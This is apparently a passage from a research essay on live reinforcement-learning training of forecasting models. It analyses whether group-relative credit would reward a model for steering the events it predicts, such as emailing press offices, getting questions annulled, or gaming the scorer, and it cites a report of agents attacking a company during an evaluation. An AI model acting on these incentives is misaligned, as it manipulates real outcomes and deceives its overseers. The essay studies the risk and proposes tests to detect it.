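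At 20:00, the model being trained makes four attempts at each question. It must use a simple Google search tool at least once per attempt. The system stores the forecasts, and at 20:30 the next day, other programs look up the outcomes on the source websites. Each attempt then receives a reward of minus its Brier loss, or −1 if it didn't give a valid probability, and GRPO updates the model.

Han and colleagues trained three small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on real-world forecasts for eight days. They saved a version of each model every day and later tested all the versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier loss and calibration generally improved with more training. On a separate daily benchmark with harder kinds of questions, all three models did better after training, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

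Some of that improvement may have come from learning to find other people's forecasts. Han and colleagues did not block prediction markets or betting sites, which they acknowledge could give a model a large advantage. When Afifi and colleagues let models see market prices, every model they tested had a loss between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Hiding the prices raised the loss by 0.04 to 0.075.

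Before training, Han and colleagues discarded questions whose outcomes the lookup programs couldn't retrieve, either because websites published late or because the event was postponed or cancelled. These made up an average of 35.65 percent of questions over five consecutive days. At that rate, about 322 questions a day remained, which would give each model roughly 10,300 scored forecasts in eight days.

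### What a search tool can change

FutureWorld's training meets both conditions for rewarding influence: the outcome is still undecided when the model makes its forecast, and each attempt's score depends on that outcome. The models therefore have an incentive to influence outcomes but almost no ability to do so.

The models can't send email, post anything, trade, or write to the websites that supply the outcomes. Han and colleagues describe storing the forecasts unpublished until the outcomes are known, so nobody can read and react to them unless someone leaks them.

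The main way left for the model to influence the outcome is through its searches. If a question asked which terms people will search for most tomorrow, the model's own queries might count towards the answer, but a few queries from four attempts would be negligible among the millions that other people make. If the tool opened web pages as well as listing them, the owners of small sites might notice the visits and react, as the press office did in the takeover example. Neither effect is likely to change the temperature in Dallas.

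Han and colleagues report no steering, but they describe no test for it. Small models with a search tool and one day to act would be unlikely to steer events even if the training strongly favored it, so FutureWorld is very weak evidence about whether live training produces a tendency to steer.

### How group credit treats steering

Han and colleagues also don't discuss what would happen in their training if an attempt changed the event being forecast. The answer below is inferred from the formula for group credit, not from an experiment.

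Suppose the model could send email and made four attempts at the same forecast. In three, it does nothing to influence the event and forecasts 50 percent. In the fourth, it sends a message that makes the event happen and forecasts 95 percent. All four attempts are scored against the same outcome, so the first three each score −0.25 and the fourth scores −0.0025, which is 0.186 above the average of −0.188. The fourth attempt would gain just as much if the model had guessed 95 percent without sending the message and the event had happened anyway, but it would gain nothing if the model had sent the message and forecast 50 percent.

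Training can therefore distinguish steering from a lucky guess only over many questions. If the event has an even chance when nobody interferes, the guess scores 0.186 above average half the time and 0.489 below average the other half, so its average credit is −0.152. If the message raises the chance to 95 percent, the attempt that sends it has an average credit of +0.152. Training would gradually discourage the guess and reinforce the combination of message and confident forecast.

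More generally, suppose there are G attempts and all but one forecast m. The remaining attempt changes the event's chance to c and honestly forecasts c. Its average credit is

(1 − 1/G)(c − m)²

The credit grows with the distance between the event's new probability and the other attempts' forecasts. A lone predictor instead gains by pushing an event's probability toward 0 or 1. The table compares the average gain from steering with the average gain from an honest attempt that leaves the event alone.

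| Event's chance without steering, as the other attempts forecast | Chance after steering | Gain if each attempt is credited with its own score | Gain under group credit, with four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 95 percent | 0.203 | 0.152 |
| 90 percent | 95 percent | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| 90 percent | 5 percent | 0.043 | 0.542 |

Under group credit, preventing an event that the other attempts forecast as likely earns almost 300 times as much as making it slightly more likely, though prevention will usually be much harder. An attempt that does this is in the same position as a trader who profits by causing something the market didn't expect, or as one of Hudson's competing predictors when its rivals disagree with it.

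This reward would shrink as steering became a habit. Once the model expects the message and forecasts 95 percent in all four attempts, they all score the same, and the attempt that sends the message gets no credit for it. Training would then stop reinforcing the habit but wouldn't remove it.

Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average doesn't change the expected direction of training. Their proof assumes that, given the evidence, the forecasts are independent of the outcome. That holds for past events, but not if the model can change the outcome during an attempt and adjust its forecast to match.

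Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the original GRPO that Han and colleagues cite, would strengthen the incentive for small acts of steering. When three attempts score the same and the fourth does better, the fourth gets a credit of about 1.73 however small its lead. If the event happened, raising its chance from 90 to 95 percent would therefore earn as much credit as a far larger change. An unfounded forecast of 95 percent would earn the same credit.

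If one of the four attempts at a question got it annulled, all four would drop out of training, so the message that caused the annulment would be neither reinforced nor discouraged. The model would gain from annulment only by avoiding a below-average score, whereas under some other scoring conventions an annulled question counts as a perfect forecast.

Training also assigns credit to whole attempts. In *Future-as-Label*, for example, every word of an attempt's reasoning gets the same credit. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that outcome rewards are a poor guide to which intermediate actions helped. If an attempt contained one email and ten searches, a good score would reinforce all eleven actions. It might take many such attempts for training to favor the email over the searches.

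### Live questions without live rewards

Developers can train models on new questions without rewarding them for influencing the answers. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EvoForesight that does this. Each day, it uses news from 125 websites to write questions that resolve the next day. While a question is open, a "search team" of language-model agents gathers evidence, and a "predict team" uses it to make a forecast. The system saves the evidence and waits for the outcome. Only then does the predict team make new forecasts from the saved evidence, and the system trains it on those.

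The model makes its new forecasts from saved evidence after the event, so they can't change it. Chen and colleagues chose this design mainly because a model that searched the web after an event could look up the answer instead of forecasting. Training only on saved evidence also stops a model rewarded for outcomes from learning to manufacture evidence that gives away the answer. Training never changes the parameters of the search agents, which improve through written advice drawn from past searches. The program that judges those searches isn't given the outcomes, so neither training nor the advice process would reward a search agent for sending an email that changed an event.

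EvoForesight also fine-tunes models on saved forecasts that turned out well, and this part of the design offers less protection. If people had read those forecasts while the questions were open, picking the successful ones could reward forecasts that had influenced the events they predicted.

Keeping outcomes away from the search team may not reduce accuracy much. Ye and colleagues trained a model to find articles and forecast from them together, then measured the two skills separately by giving the same saved articles to different models. The articles that the trained model found reduced the Brier loss by only 0.011 to 0.016, while its better use of the same articles reduced it by about 0.06.

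Another option is to score forecasts against market prices instead of outcomes. Levy rewarded models for matching current Polymarket prices on 512 questions. The most successful model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended up closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. A model trained this way gets no reward for influencing the event, though it could gain by influencing the price if it were able to trade before the developers recorded it. It also learns to agree with the market, so it isn't rewarded for correcting the market's mistakes.

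*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses grading a forecaster's research against a list of criteria, because a lucky guess may be correct and a well-supported forecast may be wrong. A grade that ignores the outcome would also remove the incentive to change the event, but the model could then raise its grade by making its research look better than it is.

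### What would raise the risk

The most obvious change would be to add tools that can write or trade. Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on each of 1,265 test questions and estimated a profit of $52 for their model, against $39 for o1. They didn't use profit as the training reward. If developers rewarded a model for real trading profits, each purchase would give it a stake in the outcome, and it might hold far more than one share.

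Publishing the forecasts would also give the model influence, but the effect of that influence on training depends on how credit is assigned. Suppose a newspaper publishes the average of four attempts at a forecast for the struggling theater, whose donors react to forecasts. Under group credit, the donors' reaction is common to all four attempts, so comparing the attempts with each other cancels it out. If the attempts are close together, training moves them towards the self-consistent forecast of 1/3.

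The result changes if each attempt is compared with a baseline that doesn't depend on the outcome. Turtel and colleagues got their best accuracy with such a method, ReMax, whose baseline is a learned estimate of the expected reward. In live training, ReMax would credit each attempt for its share of the donors' reaction. The forecast would settle at 30 percent if the newspaper published the average of four attempts, and at 0 if it published a single one. A developer who switched methods to improve accuracy could therefore expose the model to an incentive that the old method had masked.

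Running many copies of a model makes it more likely that at least one will do something rare. If a model emails somebody who can affect the event in 1 percent of its attempts, there is a 4 percent chance that at least one of four attempts will do so. With a thousand attempts, it is almost certain. *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe from the AI company Thinking Machines, already uses 32 forecasts per question. Copies might also read each other's published forecasts and treat them as evidence.

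Questions that take longer to resolve give a model more time to act on the event. They also let developers reward early forecasts for the success of later ones. Ye and colleagues credit each dated forecast only with its own score and leave credit across dates to future work. In live training, such credit would increase the reward for steering the event early. Suppose a model forecasts an event on four dates, and on the first date it takes an action that raises the event's probability from 50 to 95 percent. The action reduces the expected loss on each forecast by 0.2025. Training would credit the action with only that reduction if each forecast is credited with its own score, but with a total reduction of 0.81 if the credit covers all four dates.

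More capable models may also try harder to learn how they are scored. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that attacked an outside company during a hacking evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's automatic scorer.

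Live training might include questions whose outcomes a few people can decide, such as the one in FutureWorld's daily benchmark about which words Google will say on its next earnings call. Developers could leave such questions out and lose very little.

### Tests for steering

The simplest test of whether forecasts influence events is to publish a random half of them and seal the rest. If published and sealed forecasts come true at different rates, people are reacting to the published ones. Suppose sealed forecasts favor the right outcome about half the time and publication raises this to 55 percent. The difference would reach two standard errors with about 800 resolved questions in each group, or about five days of questions at FutureWorld's rate. Detecting an effect of one percentage point would take about four months. A positive result would show that the forecasts influence events, but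 not that training had selected them for that influence.

If a model can send email, developers could silently block a random half of its outgoing messages and compare how events turn out when messages are delivered and when they are blocked. This measures the messages' effect even if the model sends them only to gather information. The comparison should include every question on which the model tried to send a message, because the model may write mostly about unusual events.

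To find out whether training creates the tendency to manipulate outcomes, researchers need to train two copies of the same model in almost identical ways. They could build a simulated world in which the forecaster can email company press offices. For one copy, an email may lead a press office to change its plans, which changes the outcome, while for the other the outcome is fixed in advance. The replies would have to be equally informative for both copies. If emailing increased equally in both, the model would probably have learned that emails are a good source of information. If it increased more in the copy whose emails could change the outcome, training would have reinforced influence. A rise in emailing from 2 to 6 percent of attempts would be easy to detect with 500 attempts from each copy.

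*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the archive-based environment in which Ye and colleagues trained their model, could provide a control that uses real events whose outcomes are already fixed. It replays past questions and shows the model only the evidence available on each date. Researchers could train one copy of a model on live questions and another on a later replay of the same questions, then give both the same email tool in a simulation and compare how they use it. They would have to keep the evidence as similar as possible, because a live search and an archive return different pages. The test should use models at least as capable as the ones developers plan to deploy.

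FutureWorld's unused questions, about 1,550 a day on average that pass the filters but never reach the model, could serve as a further check. If the model were getting questions annulled, a larger share of the questions it saw would remain unresolved than of the unused ones. About 36 percent usually remain unresolved, and an increase of five percentage points would reach two standard errors in a single day. A fixed outside forecaster could also predict both sets, to test whether the events the model forecasts become unusually easy or hard to predict. For a fair comparison, the developers would have to choose at random which questions the model sees and keep questions about the same event together, because warming a thermometer in Dallas would change the answer to every question about the city's temperature that day.
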